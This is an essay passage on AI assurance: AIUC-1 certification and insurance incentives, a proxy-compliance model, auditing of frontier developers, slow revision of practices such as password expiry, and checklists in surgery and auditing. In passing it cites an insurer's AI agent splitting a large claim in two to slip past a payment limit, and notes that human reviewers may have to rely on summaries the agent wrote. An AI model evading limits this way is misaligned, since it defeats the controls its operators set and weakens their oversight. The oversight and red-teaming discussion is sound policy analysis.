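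AIUC-1 is revised more often than most credentials. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), AIUC updates the standard every quarter, and the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents. Certificates last a year, but the agent must pass new technical tests each quarter. Mindgard sells security testing, so it benefits when companies must test often. Even so, AIUC could remove a mistaken requirement much sooner than a committee that revises its standard every few years.

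### Whether insurance keeps the certifier honest

Most certifiers lose little beyond some damage to their reputation when a certified client causes harm. AIUC's founders say their company is different because it also sells insurance for the agents it certifies, so it will suffer if its tests are too easy and those agents cause losses. The show notes for *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with one of the founders, describe the tester as having "skin in the game".

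Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed most where the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that AIUC's combined roles create a conflict of interest at every step.

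How much AIUC loses when an agent goes wrong depends on its contracts with insurers. Outside insurers back its policies, which cover losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Mindgard says AIUC is not itself a licensed insurer. On this account, a partner pays the claims, while AIUC designs the policies, sets prices and earns commission, some of which may depend on how few claims come in.

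If that is right, AIUC has much less at stake than an insurer would. Suppose a policy costs $200,000 a year and AIUC keeps 15% of it, or $30,000 (both figures are invented). If the agent causes a $10 million loss, the insurer pays it. AIUC may lose a bonus and, if claims keep coming, its partner. That is still more than an ordinary auditor would lose, but the loss of a partner is a distant threat, and failing a client costs AIUC money immediately.

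Insurance also works better for some harms than others. An agent that often issues wrong refunds will soon produce claims, and AIUC can tighten the relevant control or raise the price. A very rare disaster produces no claims until it happens, and may then cost far more than $50 million. An agent that treats some job applicants unfairly may produce few claims because most of those applicants never find out. AIUC-1's section on society covers misuse that could threaten national security, and claims records will provide little evidence of whether those controls work.

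Insurance can also make the seller less careful, because it moves some of the cost of an accident to the insurer. Insurers usually respond by charging riskier clients more, or by making clients pay the first part of any loss. Whether this works for AI agents depends on how well AIUC's own tests can distinguish risky agents from safe ones.

The best argument for attaching insurance to a standard may be the data it produces. An exam board rarely learns whether the practices it tests prevent harm, but an insurer can compare the claims of clients who adopted a control with those of clients who didn't. If AIUC published such comparisons, outsiders could check which parts of the standard were worth keeping. That will take time, because the insurance is new and will have produced few claims. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says it was the first company with an AIUC-1-backed policy.

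### What the accountants add

On 19 October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, announced a joint certification that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of AIUC-1 and SOC 2, a type of report that the AICPA governs.

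In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's general controls, such as who can access customers' data. Business customers often ask for one before they buy software. AIUC-1 tests for faults specific to AI agents, which SOC 2 does not cover, but it focuses more on the agent than on the company around it. A buyer therefore learns more from having both. The partnership also gives AIUC-1 the support of an old profession with its own rules on independence.

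SOC 2 auditors have a conflict of interest because the companies they audit choose and pay them. Zeltser writes that auditors compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened SOC's credibility. Many buyers only want to know whether a supplier has a report, so the supplier has little reason to pay for a thorough one. An auditor can keep the price down by reusing text across clients and examining little evidence for each.

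The same competition could affect the part of AIUC-1 that auditors control. According to the podcast's notes, nobody can turn the certification into a cheap commodity, because an agent either passes thousands of simulated attacks or it doesn't. That is a good argument about the technical tests, which AIUC runs, but it doesn't cover the auditor's review of policies and records. Zeltser adds that some of the safety and society controls involve judgement and can be satisfied with documents alone. Mindgard disagrees about safety, saying AIUC-1 requires adversarial tests there too.

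The Gujarat case suggests that buyers of either report could ask how many hours the auditor worked, what evidence they examined and roughly how much the audit cost. If the fee is too low to cover the stated work, the auditor probably didn't do all of it.

### When it pays to appear compliant

An audit that covers only what is easy to show may not make a company reduce harm, even if the auditor is honest. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this mathematically with two players: a vendor that sells an AI system and a deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, that buys and uses it.

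The vendor makes two choices. It decides how open the system will be to inspection, *t*, and how much to spend on making it safer. Without precautions the chance of harm is *θ*, and a level of mitigation *e* reduces it to *θ − e*. Customers or certifiers set a minimum level of openness, and nobody buys a system below it. After buying, the deployer decides how closely to monitor the system, *m*. If harm occurs, the vendor pays a penalty only if usable evidence comes to light. The chance of that is

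*p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)*

where *α* and *β* measure how much openness and monitoring help. Independent auditors add a further amount, *Δ*, which the vendor cannot control. The vendor's expected penalty is then

*λF × (θ − e) × (p + Δ)*

where *λF* is the size of the penalty.

The vendor never goes beyond the minimum level of openness, because more openness would cost money and produce more evidence against it without winning more customers. It decides how much risk to mitigate by comparing the cost of mitigation with the penalties it would avoid. In the paper's worked example, the risk *θ* is 0.6, the minimum openness is 0.2 and the other cost and penalty terms equal 1. If nobody monitors and there are no independent auditors, the chance of evidence is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 0.18. The vendor then removes only 0.18 of the 0.60 risk, although removing all of it would be best for society. Burnat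 and Davidson use the term "proxy compliance" for this gap in a vendor that meets every visible requirement.

Monitoring by the deployer reduces the gap only if the deployer can act on what it finds. A hospital that has built its procedures around one vendor's system cannot easily switch vendors, so it has less reason to look for faults. The model represents this difficulty as a switching cost, *s*.

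| Situation | Switching cost (*s*) | Independent audit (*Δ*) | Risk removed | Chance of harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to switch, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier to switch, no independent audit | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier to switch, strong independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

In this example, most of the reduction in risk comes from independent auditing. Under the same equations, a *Δ* of about 0.42 would remove all the risk even if switching stayed as hard as in the first row. The numbers are illustrative, though, and Burnat and Davidson did not estimate them from real companies. Their model also has only one vendor and one round of choices, so it leaves out the damage an accident might do to a vendor's reputation.

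Appearing compliant is therefore more profitable than being compliant when the visible requirement costs little to meet, when penalties depend on evidence that the vendor largely controls, and when few outsiders can check. Difficulty in switching makes this problem worse, but the problem can arise without it. Mandatory incident reports would help by revealing other evidence, and so would liability based on the harm itself. Raising the minimum level of openness also helps, so a demanding certificate could be of some benefit in this model.

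The model does not give auditors interests of their own, though Burnat and Davidson note that captured or ceremonial auditing would add little to *Δ*. The Gujarat plants fit this well, since before the reform they polluted heavily despite having certified auditors and a regulator with severe penalties. The reform made the auditors' reports harder to influence, and the dirtiest plants then cut their pollution, even though the limits and penalties stayed the same.

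### Who would pay to audit frontier developers

Lawmakers are considering, and in one state have adopted, schemes that could extend the auditee-pays model to frontier AI. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, by the research group LawAI, describes several schemes for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that would check developers with the government's approval. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed ones. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which up to five such bodies may certify companies. A certificate would help a company in court but not fully protect it. LawAI says that developers would typically select and pay the organisation that certifies them under these schemes.

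LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on their assessments. That would be a stronger incentive than a commission, and an insurer facing a large loss would have good reason to hire a demanding evaluator. But the requirement would have the same weakness as all insurance against very rare disasters, which is that an insurer's losses are limited to what it has.

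Another approach is to pay assessors from a common fund. Many assessors of general-purpose AI are small and could easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess, according to one such plan published by Tech Policy Press. Donors have interests too. Fortune (2026) reported that AIUC helps fund AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits of frontier AI. AIUC would probably gain if such audits became normal, but AVERI has several other funders, and its argument may be right whoever funds it.

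A common fund would also reproduce only one part of the Gujarat scheme. Someone other than the developer would still have to choose the assessor, and a second team would need enough access to the model to repeat a sample of the tests.

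## Why certified practices change slowly

Even an assessor with no financial ties to a developer works from requirements written months or years earlier. If researchers find that one of those requirements does no good, exam boards, standards committees, auditors and legislators each have to change their own documents, on their own schedules. This has already happened in information security, with the rule that made office workers change their passwords every few months.

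### How old the AIGP's content is

IAPP approved version 2.1 of the AIGP's body of knowledge on 9 September 2025 and began testing candidates on it on 2 February 2026, when the content was almost five months old. If IAPP uses this version for a year, as it did with the previous one, the content will be about 17 months old by the end of that year.

IAPP needs some of the time between approving a new exam version and putting it into effect, because trainers have to rewrite their courses and candidates have to study. The statistical work also takes time. IAPP told people who sat the new exam in February 2025 to expect their scores in four to six weeks. But the gap can be much shorter. According to IAPP's *The AIGP Body of Knowledge* (2025), the exam board approved version 2.0.1 only 13 days before it took effect, perhaps because it differed little from its predecessor, version 2.0.0.

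New versions have arrived only about once a year, despite the six-monthly reviews that IAPP promised in 2023.

Individual exam questions can last much longer than a version of the outline. IAPP produces several forms of the exam, each with its own mix of questions, and typically updates 10% to 15% of each form a year. If it picked those questions at random, between 61% and 73% of a form would be unchanged after three years. An old question can still be a good one, since the right answer to "Who is responsible for this system?" may hold for decades. The 2025 revision, which removed a whole domain, may have changed more than the usual share of questions.

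### Comparing the delay with AI progress

METR estimated in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a human expert would need, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. Over *t* months, the horizon grows by a factor of

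*2^(t/3.6)*

At that rate, task length grows by a factor of about 2.5 in the five months between approval and the first exam. Over 17 months it grows by a factor of about 25, so a task that takes a person one hour becomes one that takes 25 hours.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

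The AIGP will not necessarily be 25 times out of date. Time horizons measure what models can do, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, and progress is slower on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A risk practice also becomes obsolete only if it depends on models being unable to do something they can now do. For example, a rule that every AI system must have a named owner is about as useful with a strong model as with a weak one.

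Capability tests are different because they stop being informative once models pass nearly all of their tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes this happening to METR's tasks. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By early March, METR had already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's suite had too few long tasks for a precise estimate. If the AIGP board had approved a question about that suite in September 2025, METR would have needed harder tasks within about a month of the first exam.

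### Renewing a credential without a second exam

AIGP holders never have to take the exam again. IAPP's *Continuing Professional Education Policy* (2025) requires 20 hours of education every two years and a $250 fee, which membership covers. Holders may retake the exam instead. Someone who passes on the last day of version 2.1, in early February 2027, will be certified until the end of February 2029, when the content of their exam will be nearly three and a half years old.

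The 20 hours can come from conferences, web seminars, teaching, mentoring or writing. Reading counts too, at one hour per 40 pages, up to five hours. Holders report most outside activities themselves, and IAPP audits a random selection each month. It permanently revokes the credentials of anyone who claimed hours for an activity they did not do.

This system could keep people more up to date than the exam does. A holder can learn about a new study the week it comes out, long before IAPP could turn it into an exam question. But holders choose what to study, and the same hours can count towards several IAPP credentials. According to PLI's *Privacy CPE*, IAPP no longer requires half of the 20 credits to be specific to the holder's certification. A lawyer with a privacy credential and an AIGP could apparently renew both with hours spent mostly on privacy.

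ISACA is stricter about what its members study to stay certified, and requires AAIA holders to study AI every year. They also renew every three years without another exam, according to O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, an entry in the US government's careers database. The database's AAISM entry lists the same three-year cycle, with renewal through continuing education.

Continuing education is better at adding new knowledge than at getting people to drop outdated knowledge. A security manager can attend 20 hours of good talks and still enforce a password rule they learned for an exam ten years earlier.

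### Where forced password changes came from

American government advice on password lifetimes goes back at least to the National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline on User Authentication Techniques for Computer Network Access Control* (1980), which included a section on them. The Department of Defense's *Password Management Guideline* (April 1985) and the Bureau's *Password Usage* (May 1985) followed.

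The Defense Department had a mathematical reason for expiry. If a password lasts for a time *L*, an attacker can make *R* guesses per unit of time and there are *S* possible passwords, then the chance of a successful guess is about

*P = L × R / S*

The security researcher Steven Bellovin, then at AT&T, summarised the method for setting password lifetimes in a 1988 mailing-list discussion. An administrator works out how long an attacker would need to try every password, then sets the lifetime to a small fraction of that time. Halving the lifetime halves the chance that an attacker guesses the password before it expires.

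Barry Shein, replying in *Lynn R Grant: Password Aging*, calculated that trying every eight-character password drawn from a set of 100 characters would take 31,709 years at 10,000 guesses a second. A hundredth of that is 317 years, so he proposed changing passwords once a century "just to be safe".

The joke assumes random passwords, which people rarely choose, but it shows that the formula did not lead to any particular interval. With modern hardware, an attacker with a stolen file of badly protected passwords might make ten billion guesses a second and exhaust Shein's list in under 12 days. A hundredth of that is less than three hours, which is too short an interval for any employer to require.

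Another, simpler reason for expiry was that changing a password would lock out anyone who had stolen it unnoticed. That argument doesn't lead to an exact interval either, and official intervals became shorter without an argument that did. The 1985 Defense Department guideline recommended a maximum password lifetime of one year. A later department control, which STIG Viewer's *IAIA 1* reproduces, required a change at least every 90 days.

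NIST, the Bureau's successor, further supported the practice in 2003 with a guide by one of its managers, Bill Burr. Burr told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2017 that he had wanted to use data on real passwords but found very little. He was under pressure to publish, so he relied heavily on a paper from the 1980s.

### Testing whether expiry worked

Twenty-five years after the 1985 guideline, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) reported in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* what they called the first large-scale study of whether password expiry locked attackers out. They obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which required everyone to choose a new password every three months. People used these accounts for email and payroll, so they had good reason to choose carefully.

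The researchers first cracked as many passwords as they could. For 7,752 accounts, they knew at least one password and had a later one to look for. They wrote a program that started from an old password and tried the small changes people tend to make, such as turning a 1 into a 2, replacing "!" with "@", or moving the digits to the front. They used four-fifths of the accounts to train the program on which changes to try first, and tested it on the rest.

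The most successful version found the later password for 41% of accounts, averaging less than three seconds for each one it broke. This attack requires unlimited guesses, which an attacker would have with a stolen encrypted file. Websites usually lock an account after a few wrong guesses, so the researchers also looked for quick successes. A simpler version broke 17% of accounts in fewer than five guesses on average. Among people who had already altered an old password in one of these ways, the more thorough attack worked 63% of the time.

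Expiry still defeated the attack on most accounts. The 41% figure may be too high for users in general, because the researchers had to leave out accounts whose passwords they could not crack. But a real attacker could try more kinds of password change than they did. The researchers also had no comparable university without expiry, so they could not measure whether the rule led people to choose weaker passwords in the first place.

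Zhang and colleagues suggested that it might be appropriate to abandon password expiry, perhaps while requiring much stronger passwords. That seems a fair reading of their evidence, because the rule made everyone change passwords several times a year for protection that an attacker could often get around in seconds.

### The reversal

British government security advisers recommended against regular password expiry in 2015. NIST followed in June 2017, seven years after the North Carolina study. Its *Special Publication 800-63B* said that organisations "SHOULD NOT" require periodic changes, but had to force a change if there was evidence that a password had been compromised. NIST explained in an FAQ that people choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to replace them, and often just increase a number in the old one.

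NIST used the words "SHOULD NOT", which its guideline defines as discouraging an action without prohibiting it (OpenID Foundation Japan copy, 2019). Within weeks of the guideline's release, security managers at American universities were discussing whether to act on it. Miguel Hernandez, who ran information security for a group of Arizona colleges, wrote that staff asked him every week when he would end forced password changes. He pointed out that the new advice was only a recommendation.

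Emery Rudolph of the University of Maryland replied that many people and programs handle stored passwords, so a leak is always possible and regular changes limit the damage. He urged "extreme caution" about dropping rules based on decades of experience. Mark Jones (2017), in *Re: NIST SP 800-63B and Passwords*, thought universities should stop burdening users and require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. VACB Community Banker (2019), a magazine for bankers, was still warning readers not to rewrite their policies before they understood the difference between "should" and "shall".

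NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, published in July 2025, states that organisations "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically", with the same exception for a compromised password. A password that is an account's only protection must now have at least 15 characters. According to NIST, the revision took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 comments. The document history in Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues' *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) dates the first public draft to December 2022. The guidelines are voluntary for private companies, so even "SHALL NOT" does not bind most employers.

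The payment-card industry has only partly dropped scheduled password changes. Its security standard, PCI DSS, used to require a new password at least every 90 days. Version 4.0.1, published in 2024, keeps that interval for accounts protected only by a password, unless the company continuously analyses each account's security and adjusts access in real time. The standard now requires a second factor for most access to systems that hold card data, so the 90-day rule applies mainly in less sensitive parts of a company's network, where it can contradict NIST's guidance.

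### Who had a reason to keep the rule

The best evidence of pressure from audits comes from Microsoft, which removed password expiry from its recommended Windows settings in 2019. Aaron Margosis, who announced the change, explained that auditors used those settings as a checklist. If Microsoft recommended that passwords expire after 60 days, a company with better protections and no expiry would be marked down and might have to go back to 60 days, even though its own security staff could know the rule was pointless.

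Some trainers defended password expiry. Abernathy, Lang and McMillan, who worked for the security training company N2K, published their disagreement with NIST's 2017 advice. McMillan argued that expiry was sound but that people carried it out badly, and that better training or software that rejects similar passwords could fix this. Zhang and colleagues had already considered such software. Their strongest attack applied up to three of 534 possible changes to the old password, and they doubted that anyone could explain to a frustrated user which new passwords were off limits.

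Lang's better argument was that websites can take months to disclose a breach, so it is safer to assume a password will leak and make sure the stolen one is out of date. NIST's exception for compromised passwords helps only once somebody has noticed the compromise.

The exams were also slow to drop password expiry as a topic. CompTIA's published objectives for the version of Security+ it launched in November 2023 list "expiration" and "age" under password best practices, six years after NIST's reversal. The objectives don't show which answers CompTIA marks as correct, and a good question could ask when expiry is unnecessary. But a trainer who works through the list would have to teach expiry as a best practice or explain why it no longer is one.

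| Group | Possible reason to keep expiry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | A 90-day setting is quick to check | Microsoft described the pressure from audits; the motive is inferred |
| Security managers | They may take the blame if a breach follows a relaxed rule | Their caution is documented in 2017 emails; fear of blame is inferred |
| Trainers | They have taught the rule for years | N2K's trainers defended it publicly; a commercial motive is inferred |
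| Exam writers | A fixed rule makes an easy question | Expiry was on CompTIA's 2023 list; the motive is inferred |
| Insurers | A yes-or-no question is easy to put on an application form | Inferred |

SC Magazine's *Shift in password strategy from NIST* reported that security staff who held on to old standards had stalled the change. They may have done so because a manager who stopped requiring regular password changes could be blamed for a later breach, while nobody held managers responsible for the time thousands of employees spent inventing new passwords. That imbalance could keep a rule in place even if everyone involved wanted better security.

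### Phishing training

Password expiry might be an unusual case, because it began when computers were very different. Training against phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, is a newer practice with better early evidence. In *School of Phish*, a 2009 experiment by Kumaraguru and colleagues, 515 people at Carnegie Mellon University received simulated phishing emails. Those who got a short lesson after clicking were less likely to fall for later emails, and the benefit lasted at least 28 days.

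Larger studies of ordinary employees have been less encouraging. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho and colleagues (2025) ran an eight-month experiment with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. They sent ten simulated phishing campaigns. Employees who clicked on a bad link saw either just an error page or one of several kinds of training, depending on the group to which they had been randomly assigned.

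Across the experiment, the failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a message about updating their Outlook password, but about 31% fell for one about a change to the vacation policy.

The researchers also examined the yearly security course that all employees had to take. People completed it at different times, so if it worked, those who had taken it recently should have failed less often than those who had taken it many months before. The researchers found no significant relationship between failure rate and time since training. This part of the study was not randomised, but it is hard to see why recent trainees would have been unusually careless.

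The effect was small partly because most people spent less than a minute on the training page, and many closed it at once. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were about 19% less likely to fail later, though people willing to finish a lesson may have been more careful anyway. The study measured clicks on simulated emails at one organisation, not actual break-ins. It gives good reason to doubt the usual forms of training, but less reason to rule out all training.

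A health system that found these results convincing still could not stop its security training. US health privacy rules require a security awareness and training programme for the whole workforce. PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, requires training when people are hired and at least once a year, and since March 2025 the training has had to cover phishing. Auditors can check how many employees completed a course much more easily than whether they learned anything from it.

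These requirements are less restrictive than the old password rule because an employer can switch to interactive lessons or focus more on login methods that phishing cannot defeat. It is too early to say that the practice is locked in, since the study came out only last year. If auditors still accept a completion rate as sufficient evidence in 2032, the delay will be as long as the one between the North Carolina study and NIST's first reversal.

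### Whether slow revision filters out fads

An exam board that is slow to add new practices can spare its candidates a lot of bad advice. Suppose ten new AI risk practices become fashionable in a year and only three of them work. A board that adds all ten at once teaches seven that don't work. It could avoid those seven by waiting two years for good evidence, but it would also leave out the three useful ones during that time. Waiting is the better policy if the useful practices are only slightly better than what they replace.

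But delay helps only if somebody tests the practices in the meantime. Security specialists had 25 years before 2010 to measure the effect of password expiry, and the rule just became more familiar. Likewise, IAPP's preference for widely accepted frameworks will filter out fads, but not mistakes that become popular.

Phishing training shows another problem with the argument. In 2009, a cautious board could have cited a real experiment that supported the training. Small early studies of AI safeguards may mislead boards in the same way, especially if researchers test volunteers or a single model.

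As Rudolph argued, caution is also a reason not to remove a practice too quickly. One study at one university could have been wrong, so it was sensible to want confirmation. By 2015, Chiasson and van Oorschot's mathematical analysis, *Quantifying the Security Advantage of Password Expiration Policies*, had found that the benefit of password expiration was small even under favourable assumptions. A five-year delay is easier to defend than the eight more years that passed before CompTIA published its 2023 list.

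The AIGP's record is better so far, given how quickly IAPP dropped ARIA. But ARIA was new and little used. Removing a practice that thousands of holders use at work would be harder, especially if courts or customers have come to expect it.

### Which AI practices are most exposed

Slow updates to certified practices are riskiest when the practices depend on a current weakness of AI systems. The delay matters even more if a practice leaves the same records whether or not it works.

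| Practice | What it assumes | Exposure to delay |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an owner for each system | Somebody in the organisation can be held responsible | Low |
| Keeping a plan to shut a system down | Staff can notice a problem and act in time | Moderate |
| Red teaming once a year | The system changes little between exercises | High if the supplier often changes the model |
| Testing with a fixed set of tasks | Models still fail some of the tasks | High |
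| Having a person approve the system's work | The person can understand and check it in the time available | High |

At METR's rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. A company that red-teams its customer-service agent every January could be relying, by December, on results from a much less capable model. Repeating the exercise whenever the model changes would avoid this and would require only a small change to the rule. Time horizons nearly double even between AIUC-1's quarterly revisions, but those revisions are frequent enough to replace most outdated tests before they do much harm.

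Human approval will be harder to fix. A reviewer can reasonably check everything an agent does in ten-minute pieces of work, but when the agent does the equivalent of three days' work at a time, the reviewer may have an hour to read a summary that the agent wrote. Companies will go on assigning reviewers because the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Yet a reviewer who approves everything unread leaves the same signatures in the file as one who checks carefully. To tell them apart, somebody would have to put known errors into the agent's work and count how many the reviewer catches.

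## What checklists do to professional judgment

A list of exam topics turns easily into a checklist. Someone who learned that a company should name an owner, assess impacts and test for bias can make each of these a line on a form, and a busy colleague can tick every line in two minutes without checking that the work was done. Much of the paperwork in AI risk has this weakness, as does a reviewer's signature.

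Checklists save lives in some settings, but whether one helps depends largely on what people use it for. Surgical teams use a list as a reminder, so that nobody forgets the antibiotics. Auditors use lists of warning signs to search for undetected fraud. Companies file completed lists as proof that they took care, in case a regulator asks. The evidence that checklists help is much stronger for reminders than for searching or proof, and problems often arise when people use one list for more than one of these purposes.

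### Reminding surgical teams of known steps

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The items include steps that everyone in the room already knows matter, such as confirming who the patient is and where to operate, checking that antibiotics were given within the last hour, and counting the sponges.

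*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patient outcomes before and after eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, introduced the list. The death rate fell by almost half. The list may have worked by getting teams to carry out safety steps more consistently. They completed all six of the steps that the researchers tracked for 34% of patients before the list was introduced and 57% afterwards.

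The WHO estimated that worldwide use of the checklist could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's health service began a national programme within weeks. From July 2010, Ontario made hospitals report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgery in the three months before and after each hospital adopted its checklist and found almost no change.

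| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in one province |
| Sample before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% (could be chance) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% (could be chance) |
| Source of the data | Trained staff who followed patients | Administrative health records |

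One explanation is that Ontario's staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, argued in an editorial, *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), that the hospitals had probably not really used the list. By 2013 nearly all of the province's large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations. Those figures are weak evidence of careful use, because teams at the eight original hospitals still missed at least one basic step for four patients in ten, even with researchers watching the results.

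Besides the checklist, each of the original hospitals had a local leader, feedback on its weak points, training for staff and a visit from the researchers. Urbach and colleagues noted that only studies with team training or a wider safety programme had matched the WHO results. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals said they had run some kind of educational programme or special effort, so training can't explain the whole difference, and if it mattered, its quality must have mattered too.

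Ontario's patients also had less to gain, since fewer were dying to begin with and most had day surgery. This probably explains part of the gap in deaths, but it explains less of the gap in complications, which fell from 10.3% to 7.1% even at the original study's hospitals in rich countries.

Finally, the original study may have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so other improvements at the eight hospitals could have contributed. The Ontario results are compatible with anything from a 20% cut in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which allows for a modest benefit but rules out a halving. A later trial in Norway had a stronger design because the researchers randomly chose the order in which surgical departments started using the list. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen et al., 2015) reports that complications in that trial fell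 from 19.9% to 11.5%.

Together, these studies suggest that a checklist prevents harm when a team uses it to talk through steps it would otherwise skip, and that ordering hospitals to use one achieves much less. Ontario also required hospitals to publish their completion rates, so a ticked box benefited the hospital even if no one had counted the sponges.

### Searching for hidden fraud

Unlike a surgical team, which knows what steps it might forget, an auditor looking for fraud doesn't know what the fraud is, and the people responsible are trying to hide it. Accounting firms have long given their auditors questionnaires listing "red flags", such as managers whose bonuses depend on this year's profit.

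Pincus (1989), in *The Efficacy of a Red Flags Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud*, gave auditors a case to assess. In one version the company's managers had committed fraud, and in the other they hadn't. Some auditors used a questionnaire and others didn't. Those who used it considered a wider range of evidence and were more consistent about which evidence they considered. But they rated the risk of fraud lower than the others did when there was fraud, and about the same when there wasn't.

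Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools in a Fraud Setting*, tested 69 auditors on a real case in which the US securities regulator had taken action. Some auditors had a standard risk checklist, and some had a standard audit programme, a ready-made list of tests. Auditors with the checklist again rated the risk lower than those without it. Those with the standard programme designed a worse set of tests, judged against a benchmark that a panel of experts had approved. They were also no more inclined to call in a fraud specialist.

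Asare and Wright used only a fraudulent company, so a checklist that made auditors less suspicious of every client would have produced the same result. Pincus also included an honest company, and the questionnaire made no difference to its rating, so the questionnaire seems to have made auditors worse at telling the two companies apart rather than less suspicious of both. Both studies were paper exercises, though, and an auditor on a real job has weeks to grow suspicious and colleagues to talk to.

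A longer checklist could falsely reassure people. Suppose a questionnaire covers 40 warning signs, and an auditor answers "no" to 37 of them. One of the other three is that the finance director won't let anyone into the main warehouse. Without the form, the auditor might think of little else. With it, the auditor might worry less about the warehouse because most of the other answers are good.

People also tend to forget what a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame. Some versions left out major causes, such as ignition faults. People who saw these versions should have assigned many more failures to "all other problems", but they raised that figure only a little. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

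Red teams that test an AI system against a list of known attacks run the same risk. A team whose list covered only payments over the limit would have missed the insurer's agent splitting a large claim in two.

### Proving that somebody did the work

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, studied what happens when organisations have to prove their good conduct to outsiders. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he described how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and government departments. Auditors could not inspect everything these organisations did, so they checked each organisation's own system for checking itself. Power called this the "control of control", and certification to ISO/IEC 42001 works the same way.

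Power called such audits "rituals of verification" because they reassure people whether or not they find out much. He thought they could go wrong in two ways. An organisation may set up an office that satisfies the auditors while everyone else works as before. Or people may change their work to suit the audit, as when researchers choose projects according to what the auditors count. After a scandal, people usually ask for more auditing and seldom ask whether auditing could have caught the problem.

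His book interprets British institutions, and he didn't measure whether audited organisations did better or worse. The Gujarat experiment suggests that he was describing only one kind of audit, because the dirtiest plants did cut their pollution once auditors measured it honestly. But he explains well how a weak audit can last for years, because the people who rely on it mostly see only that it took place.

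This can have fatal consequences. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the aircraft. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the Nimrod's safety case over the previous few years to find dangers of this sort.

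*The Nimrod Review* (2009), barrister Charles Haddon-Cave's investigation for the government, concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe, a danger that had been part of the design for decades. BAE's staff had considered the area where the fire started and rated the danger there improbable. They had left about 40% of the hazards they listed "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and the company did not tell the ministry how much remained unfinished when it handed the work over. The ministry had also hired an independent adviser, QinetiQ, whose staff supported the safety case without reading BAE's reports.

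Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believe this will treat a safety case as a document to complete. He thought a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the crash, so he wanted to keep safety cases but change them. He wanted them to be short, written with help from the people who operate the equipment, and renamed "risk cases" so that writers start by looking for danger. He also criticised audits that checked only whether people had followed the process.

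AI developers now make arguments of the same kind. METR's reviewers said which parts of Anthropic's argument they found inadequate, and the ministry needed the same from QinetiQ. A template could help a reviewer notice that part of an argument is missing, but someone still has to try to show that the argument is wrong.

### New York City's hiring audits

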